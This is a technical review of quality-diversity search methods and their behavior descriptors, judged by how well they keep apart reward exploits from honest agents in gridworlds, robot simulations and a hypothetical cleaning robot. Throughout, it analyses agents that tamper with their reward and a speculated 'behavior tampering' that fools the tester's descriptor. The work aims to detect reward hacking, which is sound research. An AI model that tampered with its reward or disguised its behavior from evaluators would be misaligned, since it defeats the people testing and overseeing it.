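Nilsen therefore gave MAP-Elites the count of each action, which ignores the order of the actions. The four counts must add up to 100, so they have 176,851 possible combinations, not the 100⁴ (100 million) he reports. If each axis is split into ten equal bins from 0 to 100, only 787 of the 10,000 cells can hold an agent.

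Algorithms that use distances do not need a grid. Nilsen compared full action sequences by their Hamming distance, which is normally the number of positions at which two sequences differ. (His formula adds up the differences between action codes, which gives the same number only if any two different actions are one unit apart.)

### Ten runs of four algorithms

All four algorithms evolved neural networks that take the state of the grid as input and choose one of the four moves. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) selects for reward and protects variety among the networks' structures and weights, but it uses no behavior descriptor. The others include MAP-Elites and novelty search, which ignores the reward.

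The fourth algorithm, novelty search with local competition, is a quality-diversity algorithm without a grid. In Nilsen's version, an agent survives if its novelty exceeds a threshold or if it earns a higher reward than its nearest neighbors in descriptor space. The threshold is 1 for the task-specific descriptors and 6 for the full action sequence.

Nilsen ran each algorithm ten times per world and descriptor type, with one million evaluations per run. To compare the descriptors, he took the highest safety score in the final population of each run. The table gives the median of these scores over ten runs:

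| World | Algorithm | Task-specific axes | Generic axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks and diamonds | Novelty search | 93 | 0 |
| Rocks and diamonds | Novelty search with local competition | 93 | 93 |
| Rocks and diamonds | MAP-Elites | 93 | 93 |
| Tomato watering | Novelty search | 11.22 | 8.94 |
| Tomato watering | Novelty search with local competition | 13.17 | 8.32 |
| Tomato watering | MAP-Elites | 13.49 | 11.7 |

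The difference between descriptor types was statistically significant in all three tomato comparisons and for novelty search in rocks and diamonds. NEAT scored poorly on safety in both worlds. In rocks and diamonds, the best safety score in its population fell to 0 on average, because NEAT replaced honest agents with tamperers that earned more reward.

### Rocks and diamonds

With task-specific axes, both quality-diversity algorithms kept an agent with the maximum safety score in all ten runs. With generic axes, each did so in eight of ten. The count of eight follows from the Mann–Whitney statistic of 40 that Nilsen reports for each algorithm. The test compares every task-specific run with every generic run and counts a tie as half a point, so a value of 40 means that eight generic runs tied with the task-specific ones and two fell short. Nilsen found no significant difference, but ten runs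 are too few to tell such a small difference from chance.

The generic descriptors worked well here partly because of splitting. An honest agent can have the diamond in the goal after about seven steps, then do almost anything for the other 93 as long as it leaves the diamond in place and keeps the rocks out of the goal. One honest strategy can therefore produce a huge number of action sequences and many combinations of action counts. Nilsen says this is why generic MAP-Elites had more agents near the maximum safety score than the task-specific version, which had to fill its cells with different arrangements of rocks.

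This protection weakened over time. Both generic quality-diversity algorithms found the safest behavior early, but their best and average safety scores then declined as tampering spread. The average fell to almost −100 for novelty search with local competition and about −50 for MAP-Elites. A longer search might have lost the honest agents in more runs.

Generic novelty search found neither good honest agents nor successful tamperers. Some runs found safe agents between 200,000 and 400,000 evaluations but later lost them. Most of the 4¹⁰⁰ sequences achieve nothing, and without the reward the algorithm did not select for the ones that move the right objects.

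### One exploit, many action sequences

In the tomato world, every algorithm that used the reward found the maximum reward within the first 100 evaluations. With task-specific axes, the quality-diversity algorithms still kept some agents that watered plants, although most of their populations were tamperers. With the full action sequence as the descriptor, novelty search with local competition ended all ten runs with only tamperers in its population. Nilsen explains that the algorithm forced the agents to take different actions, but these were just different paths to the same behavior.

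This is a measured case of splitting. The world has only one square for tampering, so closing it off would stop every agent in those populations from tampering. But a tester who counted descriptor values would report many exploits.

Two agents that tamper with their reward in the same way can have very different descriptors. No action lets an agent stand still, so it stays on the tampering square by walking into a wall. If walls block two of the four directions, an agent that arrives after 10 steps can fill the other 90 in 2⁹⁰ ways, or about 10²⁷, without leaving the square. The evolved networks may be unable to produce all of these sequences, but if one agent always walks into the first wall and another into the second, their sequences differ at 90 of 100 steps, far above the survival threshold of 6. Both count as highly novel, even though they do the same thing and earn the same reward.

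An honest agent has no such protection. Its nearest neighbors in the space of action sequences may be tamperers that made similar moves but earned more reward. With the task-specific descriptor, its neighbors are agents that watered a similar number of plants. An agent can water at most one plant per step, so one that waters 40 plants has at most 60 steps left for the tampering square. This axis therefore separates the agents that water the most plants from those that tamper the most. Nilsen concedes that the axis may be unrealistically task-specific. It comes close to measuring the intended objective directly, which a tester may not be able to do.

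MAP-Elites with action counts had an average reward of almost 30, well below the maximum of 54.19. According to Nilsen, the cells kept some of the population from tampering. For instance, an agent in a cell that requires moving equally often in all four directions may be unable to spend the whole episode pressed against a wall. However, the two quality-diversity algorithms used different generic descriptors, so the effect of the grid can't be separated from that of the action counts.

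Agents in this world can earn a safety score without watering anything, because some plants are already watered at the start. Populations made up entirely of tamperers had a median best safety score of 8.32, so the 11.7 for generic MAP-Elites is less impressive than it looks. Part of the advantage of task-specific MAP-Elites could also be luck, because plants dry out at random and a larger population has more chances of a high score. Its archive had room for up to 3,600 agents. This does not affect the finding about novelty search with local competition, which rests on the whole population rather than the best agent.

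### Whether ease of tampering explains the results

Nilsen attributes the difference between the worlds to how easy tampering is. In rocks and diamonds, an agent that tampers has to find a switch and then push several rocks, which is harder than pushing in one diamond. In the tomato world, it only has to walk to one square, which is much easier than watching for dry plants and reacting to them. He concludes that generic axes can preserve honest agents if tampering is difficult, but are much less likely to as tampering gets easier.

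The incentive to tamper explains the difference less well, because it was similar in both environments. The maximum reward is 3.2 times the maximum safety score in rocks and diamonds, and about 3.6 times the safety score of a well-trained agent in the tomato world.

But the ease of tampering does not fully explain the results, because tampering was just as easy in the tomato world with the task-specific axes, and some honest agents survived there. It also cannot explain why generic novelty search failed in rocks and diamonds, because that algorithm does not respond to the reward.

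Another possible explanation is the number of descriptor values that each behavior can occupy. An honest agent in rocks and diamonds has about 93 free steps. In the tomato world, an honest agent has few because it has to keep moving toward dry plants, while a tampering agent has around 90. Using the action sequence as the descriptor therefore splits honest behavior across many values in rocks and diamonds, but splits tampering in the tomato world. In both worlds, the behavior with more free steps did well. Behaviors with many free steps are usually also easy to find, because they need few correct moves.

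We cannot separate these explanations with only two worlds, especially since only the tomato world is random. One could test them by moving the tampering square farther from the start, or by ending the episode as soon as the agent reaches it and giving the remaining reward at once. Ending the episode would keep tampering easy but remove the free steps. Nilsen did not vary the difficulty within either world.

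### From preserving safe agents to finding exploits

Nilsen wanted to keep at least one safe agent in a population full of tamperers, and he measured success by the best safety score. That score is a poor guide to how well a descriptor serves someone testing a reward function, who wants to find the different ways of tampering. The tomato populations that failed completely by his standard would be a partial success for a tester, because they contained the tomato world's only exploit.

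The gap between reward and safety score can still serve as the separate check that identifies exploits in an archive. However, it reveals tampering only when the agent gained reward from it. For example, an agent that steps on the rock switch but leaves all the rocks outside the goal has tampered, yet its reward and safety score are equal.

The worlds provide little evidence on whether a descriptor can keep two different exploits apart. In rocks and diamonds, an agent can use the rock switch and then push in one, two or three rocks, with or without the diamond. Nilsen describes these as multiple ways to earn extra reward, and the position descriptor separates them, but removing the rock switch would stop them all. If behaviors that a single patch would stop count as one exploit, each world has only one profitable exploit. The study can therefore show whether a descriptor splits an exploit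 or merges it with honest behavior, but not whether it merges two exploits with each other.

Nilsen also suggests that easy tampering held back the honest agents, whose safety scores stopped improving early even with task-specific axes. An easy exploit could hold back the search for a difficult one in the same way, if both need skills that the search develops gradually. He also raises the risk of what he calls behavior tampering, where an agent that can change its reward function might also be able to change the function that computes its descriptor. The agent could then repeat the exploit with the highest reward while appearing novel each time, and a tester who trusted the descriptor would count each repetition as a new exploit.

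As a next step, he proposes testing whether learned descriptors, which derive their axes from data, would preserve safe agents with less manual work.

### Game memory as an unselected descriptor

Action sequences are not the only measurements available without studying the task. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the memory of the Atari 2600 game console. At each step, the memory consists of 128 whole numbers from 0 to 255, which encode things such as the positions of the player and the enemies. The descriptor is the full series of these memory states over an episode. The distance between two episodes is

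dist = Σₜ ‖mₜ − m′ₜ‖,

where mₜ and m′ₜ are the two memory states at step t and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. If one episode is shorter, its last state repeats until the lengths match.

The researchers combined this descriptor with an evolution strategy, which makes many random variations of a neural network and moves its weights toward the variations that score best. They compared the ordinary version, which uses only the game score, with one that uses only novelty and one that gives score and novelty equal weight. They tested them on 12 games, with five runs each. The table shows the median scores for the five games in which the ordinary version had tended to get stuck on a mediocre strategy:

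| Game | Score only | Novelty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 960.0 | 1,044.5 | 2,329.7 |
| Frostbite | 367.4 | 250.0 | 2,978.6 |
| Q*bert | 1,075.0 | 1,234.1 | 1,400.0 |
| Freeway | 31.1 | 22.8 | 32.3 |
| Beam Rider | 871.7 | 805.5 | 876.9 |

The combination had the highest median in all five, though only barely in Freeway and Beam Rider. It did worse than the score alone in six of the other seven games, and every version scored zero in the seventh, Montezuma's Revenge. Another version started with the score alone and gave novelty more weight whenever progress stalled. It beat the ordinary version in eight of the 12 games.

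In Seaquest, the ordinary version learned to dive to the bottom and shoot fish without coming up for air. The novelty-only version learned to surface in all five runs. The distance formula may have helped, because it sums differences over every step, which favors long episodes, and an agent that surfaces can survive longer. Conti and colleagues acknowledge this bias and report that it improves play in some games but has no effect or does harm in others.

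They conclude that novelty can be a useful signal when combined with reward, even if nobody chose the descriptor carefully for the task. The console's memory was not designed as a descriptor, and variety in some parts of it does not lead to useful exploration. But they also call the memory an informative descriptor and say the results confirm what is possible in principle with such information. The memory is far from arbitrary, since it describes everything that matters in the game. An action sequence records only the agent's choices, not their effects.

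That difference would matter in the tomato world. Two tamperers that occupy the same square but push against different walls have different action sequences, so a record of the world's state would place them closer together than a record of their actions would. Their state records would still differ, as would those from two runs of the same agent, because the plants dry out at random.

A memory descriptor can also merge exploits that differ in only a few values. Suppose one number in memory is a counter and another is a flag that changes from 0 to 1 when an agent triggers a bug. If the counters of two episodes differ by 200 at some step, the distance between the episodes at that step is 200 when the flags match and about 200.0025 when they do not, so a search based on this distance would hardly respond to the bug. Conti and colleagues did not count distinct strategies or exploits, so their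 results support using unselected axes to escape a poor strategy, but not to tell exploits apart.

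## Learning axes from sensor data with AURORA

Learned descriptors, which Nilsen proposed testing as a next step, already existed for robots. In 2019, Antoine Cully introduced a quality-diversity algorithm called AURORA (Autonomous Robots Realising their Abilities). Grillotti and Cully extended it in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) and tested it on three simulated tasks. In AURORA, the experimenter chooses what to record, such as a camera image or a series of positions, and a compression program reduces each recording to a few numbers, which serve as the behavior descriptor.

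### Search, compression and retraining

The compression program is usually an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The encoder E turns a recording s into a short code, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the recording from the code alone. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the average of

‖s − D(E(s))‖²

over all the recordings. A code of 10 numbers cannot hold everything in an image of 12,288 numbers, so training favors whatever accounts for most of the variation between images. Principal component analysis is a simpler alternative. It finds the directions in which the recordings vary most and describes each recording by its position along them.

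If s(x) is the recording that controller x produces, its descriptor is b(x) = E(s(x)). The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run a batch of random controllers, and save each one's recording and score.
2. Encode each recording to get its descriptor. At first the encoder has random weights, so the descriptors mean little.
3. Add a behavior to the archive if its descriptor is farther than a threshold d_min from every stored descriptor. A behavior that is too close to a stored one can still replace it, under a rule that considers both score and novelty.
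4. Pick behaviors from the archive, make mutated copies, run them, and return to step 2.
5. After 10 iterations, train the autoencoder on the recordings of everything in the archive, and recompute every stored descriptor with the new encoder. Do this again at iterations 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on.

AURORA has to recompute the descriptors after each training session because training the encoder can change the descriptor of every behavior, so old and new descriptors are not comparable. Training sessions become less frequent because the archive changes quickly at first and slowly later. AURORA never resets the encoder, so each session adjusts the existing axes.

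The archive is therefore both the result of the search and the training data for its axes. The axes describe how the behaviors found so far differ, and a type of behavior not yet in the archive has no influence on them.

### Archive size in a changing space

Retraining can also stretch or shrink the whole descriptor space. A threshold that admits a sensible number of behaviors before a training session might admit almost none afterwards, or almost all of them. Grillotti and Cully therefore set a target size N for the archive and adjust the threshold at every iteration:

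d_min ← d_min · (1 + K · (n − N)),

where n is the current number of behaviors and K is 5 × 10⁻⁶ in their experiments. If the target is 10,000 and the archive holds 11,000, the threshold rises by 0.5 percent per iteration until fewer behaviors qualify. Every 10 iterations, the program empties the archive and tries to add each behavior back under the current threshold, which removes those that are now too close together.

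Cully's original version calculated the threshold from the smallest sphere that contained all the descriptors, assuming they filled it evenly. This worked in two dimensions, but the archive's size became unstable in more than four. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) instead learns a grid along with the axes, using an autoencoder that assigns each recording to one of a limited set of codes.

A reward exploit could drop out of AURORA's archive during a run because the threshold rises or because retraining moves its descriptor next to another solution's. A tester would do better to log every exploit when it first appears than to rely on the final archive.

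### Tests on three simulated robots

| Task | Recording | Numbers in the recording | Hand-coded axes | Trials per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wheeled robot drives through a maze | Final image from above | 12,288 | Robot's final position | 1.28 million |
| A six-legged robot walks for three seconds | Final image from above | 12,288 | Robot's final position | 1.92 million |
| An arm pushes an air-hockey puck | Puck's position at 50 moments | 100 | Puck's final position | 128,000 |

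The standard code had 10 numbers. Grillotti and Cully compared AURORA with an otherwise similar algorithm that used the hand-coded axes, novelty search on those axes, random search, and TAXONS, an earlier method that learns its axes with an autoencoder but does not use the score. They ran each version 20 times. To measure coverage, they divided the hand-coded space into 40 × 40 cells and counted those that held any behavior, regardless of score.

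AURORA's coverage was close to that of the hand-coded version in all three tasks, although it never used the hand-coded axes. Every recording contained the final position that those axes measured, which makes this result less surprising. AURORA increased its coverage faster than TAXONS in every task. In the walking task, however, novelty search on the hand-coded axes covered substantially more than any other method. The hand-coded version also had better scores across the grid in the air-hockey task.

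The archives differed more in features that the hand-coded axes ignored. An image of the six-legged robot shows its tilt as well as its position. The researchers divided forward and sideways tilt into a 16 × 16 grid, and AURORA filled more cells than the hand-coded version whenever AURORA's code had more than two numbers. Some runs found ways to roll the robot onto its back. As in the search that produced elbow walking, nobody had chosen an axis for which way up the robot was, but here the images showed it.

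The air-hockey results were similar. For each area where the puck could stop, the researchers measured how much of the table the puck's paths to that area covered. AURORA found more varied paths than the search with hand-coded axes, which treated all paths to the same spot as one behavior.

Learning the axes also gave some similar behaviors very different codes. In the maze, when the code had only two numbers, this sometimes happened to robots that had stopped close together. A fresh encoder trained on the same final archive produced more orderly codes. The researchers suggest that a two-dimensional encoder has trouble updating its map step by step while the search explores the maze unevenly. A tester who counted codes could therefore have counted one behavior several times because of the order in which the search found behaviors.

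*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022), which Cully also co-authored, reported less favorable results for AURORA on seven other simulated tasks. The researchers gave each algorithm two hours on one graphics processor, repeated each run five times, and added up the scores of the best behavior in every filled cell. AURORA's median total was 20 to 36 percent lower than MAP-Elites's in five tasks, and 9 and 32 percent higher in the other two. The researchers warn that this measure favors MAP-Elites, because the cells came from the same hand-defined axes that MAP-Elites used in its search.

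They also tested the finished archives under conditions that favored neither method, by changing gravity, altering the power of one leg, or moving the target in a maze. AURORA did almost as well as MAP-Elites. But like the recovery from a missing leg, this result does not show that the two archives held the same kinds of behavior.

### A tampering flag lost in compression

These studies, and the later ones on RUDA, STAX and robot swarms, concern robots moving around or pushing objects. None tests whether learned axes separate reward exploits, so any conclusion about exploits must be inferred from how the compression works.

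Suppose that each recording consists of two numbers. One is the robot's final position, spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres. The other is a flag, which is 1 if the robot tampered with its reward and 0 if it did not. One behavior in 100 tampers, and the flag is independent of position. The variances are

Var(position) = 10²/12 ≈ 8.33 and Var(flag) = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

Principal component analysis with one axis keeps one direction and discards the direction at right angles to it. The average reconstruction error equals the discarded variance, which is 0.0099 if the axis follows position and 8.33 if it follows the flag. The analysis therefore keeps position, and an honest robot and a tampering robot that both stop at 4 metres get the same code.

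Finding more tampering robots would not restore the flag to the learned axes. If a share p of the archive tampers, the flag's variance is p(1 − p). Its maximum is 0.25, which is still 33 times smaller than the variance of position. If tampering also earns more proxy reward, tampering robots can replace honest ones that have nearly the same code. The archive might then consist almost entirely of tampering robots, and the flag's variance would return toward zero.

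The result also depends on the units. If position is measured in kilometres, its variance is only 0.00000833, so the analysis would keep the flag and discard position. Rescaling every measurement to the same variance would remove this dependence, but in an image it would also amplify pixels that vary only because of noise.

A neural autoencoder can learn nonlinear encodings, so it could fit both facts into one number, for example by adding 20 to the code of every tampering robot. But this would reduce the reconstruction error by only 0.0099, about 0.1 percent of the total variance, so training has little to gain from it. Principal component analysis certainly loses the flag, and an autoencoder probably would too.

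The walking task shows a similar effect in practice. When Grillotti and Cully reduced the code to two numbers, the archive still covered a wide range of positions but fewer body tilts than with longer codes. Moving the robot across the floor changes more of an overhead picture than tilting it on the spot, so a short code is more likely to record position.

A feature that is missing from the code can still show up in the reconstruction error. In the two-number example, the decoder always rebuilds the flag as its average, 0.01, so the squared error is 0.0001 for an honest robot and about 0.98 for a tampering one. Some algorithms, including one version of AURORA, favor behaviors with a high reconstruction error, called surprise, when choosing parents. But in a real image, ordinary errors across thousands of pixels could hide one small sign of tampering. Another problem is that this version of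 AURORA's coverage fell after 5,000 iterations in the walking task. Grillotti and Cully suspect that the archive had filled with unusual recordings that made the autoencoder worse.

### The cleaning robot's final camera image

Suppose a tester runs AURORA on the invented cleaning robot from the first section and records only the last image from the robot's own camera. The image has 64 × 64 pixels, each with three color values between 0 and 1.

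A covered lens gives a black image, with every value at 0. A lit wall might give 0.8 everywhere. The two images differ by 0.8 in each of their 12,288 values, so the distance between them is 0.8 × √12,288 ≈ 89. Even a very short code would keep this difference.

Suppose that an honest robot and a rug-sweeping robot finish in the same place, and their camera images both show a clean floor. If the dirt makes a bulge in the rug that changes 20 pixels by 0.2 in each color, the distance between the images is √(60 × 0.04) ≈ 1.5. The encoder would probably discard the bulge, and if the rug lies flat, the image contains no bulge at all. The robot that tips out its bin also finishes in front of a clean floor.

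The image therefore separates the behaviors that the two hand-chosen axes merged, and merges some that those axes separated:

| Pair | Distance travelled and items in the bin | Final camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the lens and facing the wall | Merged | Separate |
| Honest cleaning and sweeping under the rug | Separate | Merged |
| Honest cleaning and tipping out the bin | Separate | Merged |

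Using both descriptors together would separate all five behaviors. The camera alone is a poor choice for this robot because the reward depends on the same camera. Sweeping dirt under the rug earns points because the result looks clean on camera, so the image contains no more evidence of the exploit for the encoder than for the reward function.

The image would also separate honest cleaning runs from one another. Two honest robots that stop at opposite ends of the room would record different furniture, which could change thousands of pixels, so much of the code would describe where the robot stopped. A ceiling camera would reduce this problem, but a covered lens on the robot would then occupy only a few pixels. AURORA learns the axes, but the experimenter still has to choose the sensor, and that choice can hide an exploit just as easily as a choice of axes can.

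In Nilsen's tomato world, tampering changes what the agent sees in many places at once, so a learned code would probably capture it. In Nilsen's rocks and diamonds world, a final image would show use of the rock switch only if it included the switch's state, and even then only one square might differ.

### Several images per behavior with STAX

One way to catch the robot that tips out its bin is to record more of the episode than its end. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (Paolo, Coninx and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm called STAX that takes five images at regular intervals, encodes each one as 10 numbers, and joins the codes into a descriptor with 50 axes. For the cleaning robot, an image from the middle of the episode could show dirt back on a floor that had been getting cleaner.

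STAX alternates between two kinds of search. The first ignores the reward and looks for behaviors with high novelty or high surprise. When it finds a behavior that earns some reward, STAX starts small local searches around it, called emitters, which try to increase the reward and do not use the descriptor. STAX is designed for sparse rewards, which an agent receives only in a few situations. A tester might set the reward to the gap between the proxy reward and an independent measure of the intended objective, since that gap is zero for most behavior that isn't an exploit. Once the search had found an exploit, the emitters could improve it even if the learned axes were poor.

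The researchers ran STAX 15 times in each of three simulated environments, with 500,000 trials per run. They measured coverage on a 50 × 50 grid of final positions and compared it with that of novelty search, which used those positions directly as its descriptor:

| Environment | STAX | Novelty search on hand-coded axes |
|---|---|---|
| A two-jointed arm pushes a ball | 90.8% | 91% |
| A wheeled robot drives through a maze | 80.3% | 82.2% |
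| A 20-jointed arm moves its tip around | 78.2% | 93.3% |

STAX did worst with the 20-jointed arm because the images showed the whole arm, while the grid recorded only the position of its tip. The learned descriptor spread the search over different arm shapes that put the tip in the same place. When the researchers limited the encoder's images to the tip, coverage rose to 86.6 percent. Variety in arm shapes is not useful if only the tip matters, but a tester who does not yet know what matters may want it.

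When the autoencoder was left untrained, with its initial random weights, coverage was significantly lower in all three environments, and the search never found a reward in the ball-pushing task. Paolo and colleagues also warn that joining several codes can break one rewarding region of the hand-coded space into several regions of the learned space. A tester who counted each of those regions as a separate exploit would be splitting one exploit into several.

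### Finer distinctions near useful behaviors with RUDA

AURORA treats all variation in its recordings as equally worth covering. Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, changed this in a successor called RUDA. Every 10 iterations, a program tries to solve a task with the behaviors in the archive and saves the ones it found useful in a list of up to 200. When RUDA considers a new behavior x, it multiplies the distance to each stored behavior y by a relevance score:

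dist(x, y) = r(x) · ‖b(x) − b(y)‖,

where r(x) is 1 divided by the average distance from b(x) to its 15 nearest neighbors on the list of useful behaviors. Suppose the archive's threshold is 0.2 and a new behavior is 0.3 from its nearest stored neighbor. If its average distance to the useful behaviors is 0.5, then r(x) = 2 and the gap counts as 0.6, so the behavior enters the archive as a new one. If that average is 4, the gap counts as 0.075 and the behavior is too close. The archive therefore keeps finer distinctions near useful behaviors and coarser ones elsewhere.

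The researchers tested RUDA on a six-legged robot with three tasks: reaching targets, moving forward quickly, and rolling onto its back. They ran each method 10 times per task. RUDA's archives suited the forward-movement and rolling tasks better on average than AURORA's, and RUDA needed fewer moves to reach the targets, although hand-coded axes did best there. RUDA's archive for forward movement was less varied overall, covering fewer patterns of foot contact than AURORA's, but it covered more among behaviours that moved the robot at least 1.4 metres.

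A tester looking for exploits could mark behaviors as useful when their proxy reward far exceeds an independent measure of the intended objective. This requires at least one known exploit to start from, and it might fill the archive with small variants of that exploit. The relevance score also cannot separate behaviors with identical codes, because it only multiplies the distance between codes, which is zero in that case.

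RUDA could still help indirectly, because it changes the data on which the encoder trains. In the two-number example, suppose the archive came to hold mostly robots between 4 and 4.5 metres, half of them tampering. The variance of position would fall to about 0.02, and the flag's variance would rise to 0.25. At the next training session, principal component analysis would keep the flag and drop position. It is uncertain whether a search would reach such a mixture, particularly if the tampering robots kept replacing those that don't tamper.

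### Image embeddings and swarms of robots

A search that uses a learned descriptor can also find fewer behaviors than random sampling. In *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023) looked for the patterns that 24 simple robots can form together, such as a ring around a cluster or a line of robots chasing another robot. Each robot follows one of two controllers and has one sensor, which detects whether another robot is in front of it.

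The researchers compared three descriptors. The first was a set of hand-chosen features, such as average speed and how scattered the robots were. The second was an embedding (the list of numbers a neural network produces for an input) from a network trained on images of simpler swarms and on human labels. The third was an embedding from ResNet18, an existing network trained to sort images into 1,000 categories but not trained on swarms. Unlike AURORA's encoder, both networks stayed fixed during the search.

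For each descriptor, the researchers ran novelty search for 5,000 trials and tried 5,000 random swarms. They grouped the results into 20 clusters by descriptor, looked at the swarm nearest the center of each cluster, and counted the distinct patterns they recognized. The table shows the range of average counts across three clustering methods and two versions of each descriptor. One version also described the two types of robot separately. Each average comes from only three trials.

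| Descriptor | Novelty search | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen features | 7.67–8.67 | 5.67–7.33 |
| Network trained on swarms | 6.67–8.00 | 6.33–8.00 |
| ResNet18 | 4.00–5.67 | 7.00–8.67 |

Novelty search helped with the hand-chosen features and made little difference overall with the network trained on swarms. With ResNet18, it found fewer patterns than random sampling in every comparison.

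Mattson and colleagues think novelty search spent much of its time on disordered motion that looked new to the network but not to a person. With ResNet18, they judged 72 percent of the cluster centers from one version of novelty search and 61 percent from the other to be random and uninteresting, compared with 27 percent from random sampling. Disordered robots leave different tracks each time, so a search that rewards unusual images may keep rewarding disorder indefinitely.

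Part of the loss may have come from the clustering. In another experiment, the researchers looked at the three most novel swarms of each generation, 150 in total, and saved the patterns that interested them. They found 16.7 distinct patterns on average, compared with about 12 among 150 random swarms. So novelty search was useful when a person checked its results along the way. However, the researchers did all the judging themselves and looked at far more swarms than the 20 per run in the clustering experiment.

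A tester who uses an existing embedding to tell exploits apart should compare the search with random sampling on the same budget and check by hand whether behaviors with distant codes work differently. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) derives the axes from the states a policy visits instead of compressing recordings, and other methods learn them from people's judgments of which behaviors are similar.

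## Deriving axes from the states a policy visits with AutoQD

AutoQD (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) also learns its axes, but it starts from how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, rather than compressing a recording as AURORA does. These frequencies determine how much reward the policy receives under any reward function defined on the same states and actions.

### Occupancy measures and expected return

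At each step t, the environment is in a state sₜ and the policy π chooses an action aₜ. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. The occupancy measure of π applies the same weights to the policy's time:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

This is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, scale the expected return by the same factor and write it as

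J(π) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The expected reward at step t is each R(s, a) times the probability of being in s and taking a at that step. Adding these up over all steps, with the discount weights, gives each R(s, a) a total weight of μ(s, a). The return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure.

Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function defined on the states and actions it covers, so if the intended objective is one of these rewards, either both policies are exploits or neither is. If the occupancy measures μ₁ and μ₂ differ, the reward R = μ₁ − μ₂ gives the policies returns that differ by Σ (μ₁ − μ₂)², which is positive. Using the full occupancy measure as the descriptor would therefore assign two policies the same descriptor only if every reward on the recorded states and actions gives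 them the same return.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that one can recover a policy from its occupancy measure only in the states it visits. A policy that would tamper with its reward in a state it never reaches therefore has the same occupancy measure as an otherwise identical policy that would not.

Linearity also explains why exploits are so common. If two rewards rank policies differently, some change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) uses this to prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the intended objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same return. A second theorem from that paper, restated with a correction in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*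 (2026), covers finite sets of policies. For any intended reward and any finite set whose occupancy measures do not all lie on one line, some informative proxy is unhackable on that set even though it ranks the policies differently. An archive is a finite set, so a tester who finds no hackable pair in it cannot conclude that the proxy is unhackable in general.

### A robot with three states

Suppose the cleaning robot starts docked and is always docked, cleaning, or standing with its lens covered. The proxy reward is 1 per step if the robot is cleaning or has covered its lens, and 0 if it is docked. The intended reward is 1 only if it is cleaning, and 0 otherwise. These rewards do not depend on the action, so the example uses the share of time in each state. With γ = 0.9, the first step has weight 0.1 and all later steps together have weight 0.9.

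| Policy | Docked | Cleaning | Lens covered | Proxy return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean from the second step | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cover the lens from the second step | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Clean from the third step | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The first two policies have the same proxy return, but their intended returns differ by 0.90. The distance between their occupancy measures is √(0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.27. The two cleaning policies are only about 0.13 apart, although their proxy returns differ. A search that compared occupancy measures would therefore separate the exploit from the cleaning policies and treat the late start as a minor variation.

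A descriptor that compares policies only by the actions they choose in each state can miss such a difference. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a simulator in which a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes. The proxy reward includes the cost of insulin, so a policy trained on it gives slightly less insulin at each step than a safe reference policy does. These small reductions add up, and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

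To prevent this, the researchers penalized policies for moving away from the reference policy. The reference policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599.0. Penalizing differences in action choices gave −74.8, while penalizing differences in occupancy gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. These are medians of five runs at the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. This suggests that occupancy distinguishes intended behavior from this exploit, but the researchers did not compare exploits with one another.

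### From occupancy to four axes

In a robot simulator, states and actions are lists of continuous numbers, and two policies almost never visit exactly the same state. Comparing their occupancy measures state by state would make nearly every pair of policies look equally different. AutoQD uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead, a distance between distributions that takes into account how close the states are. Let x and y be two state-action vectors, and let

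k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

be their similarity, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The width σ sets what counts as close. If X and X′ are random draws from one policy's occupancy measure, and Y and Y′ from another's, then

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 · E[k(X, Y)].

This compares the similarity within each policy with the similarity between the two. It is zero only if the occupancy measures are identical. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) equivalently defines the MMD as the largest difference in average value over a set of functions, the unit ball of the kernel k. If those functions are rewards, two policies with an MMD of 0.01 differ in return by at most 0.01 under any of them. But the set contains only functions that change gradually, which excludes a reward with a large, narrow spike. Under such a reward, two policies can have a small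 MMD and still earn very different returns.

AutoQD approximates this distance and turns it into axes as follows:

1. Draw 100 random directions wᵢ and offsets bᵢ. For a state-action vector x, compute the features √(2/100) · cos(wᵢ · x + bᵢ). If two vectors are similar under k, their features are similar too.
2. Run each policy five times. Average the features over the steps of each run, with the weights (1 − γ)γᵗ, and then over the runs. The resulting 100 numbers are the policy's embedding, and the distance between two embeddings approximates the MMD.
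3. Apply principal component analysis to the embeddings in the archive, giving more weight to policies with higher rewards. Keep the four directions with the most variance, and rescale each one so that the middle 90 percent of the policies fall between −1 and 1.
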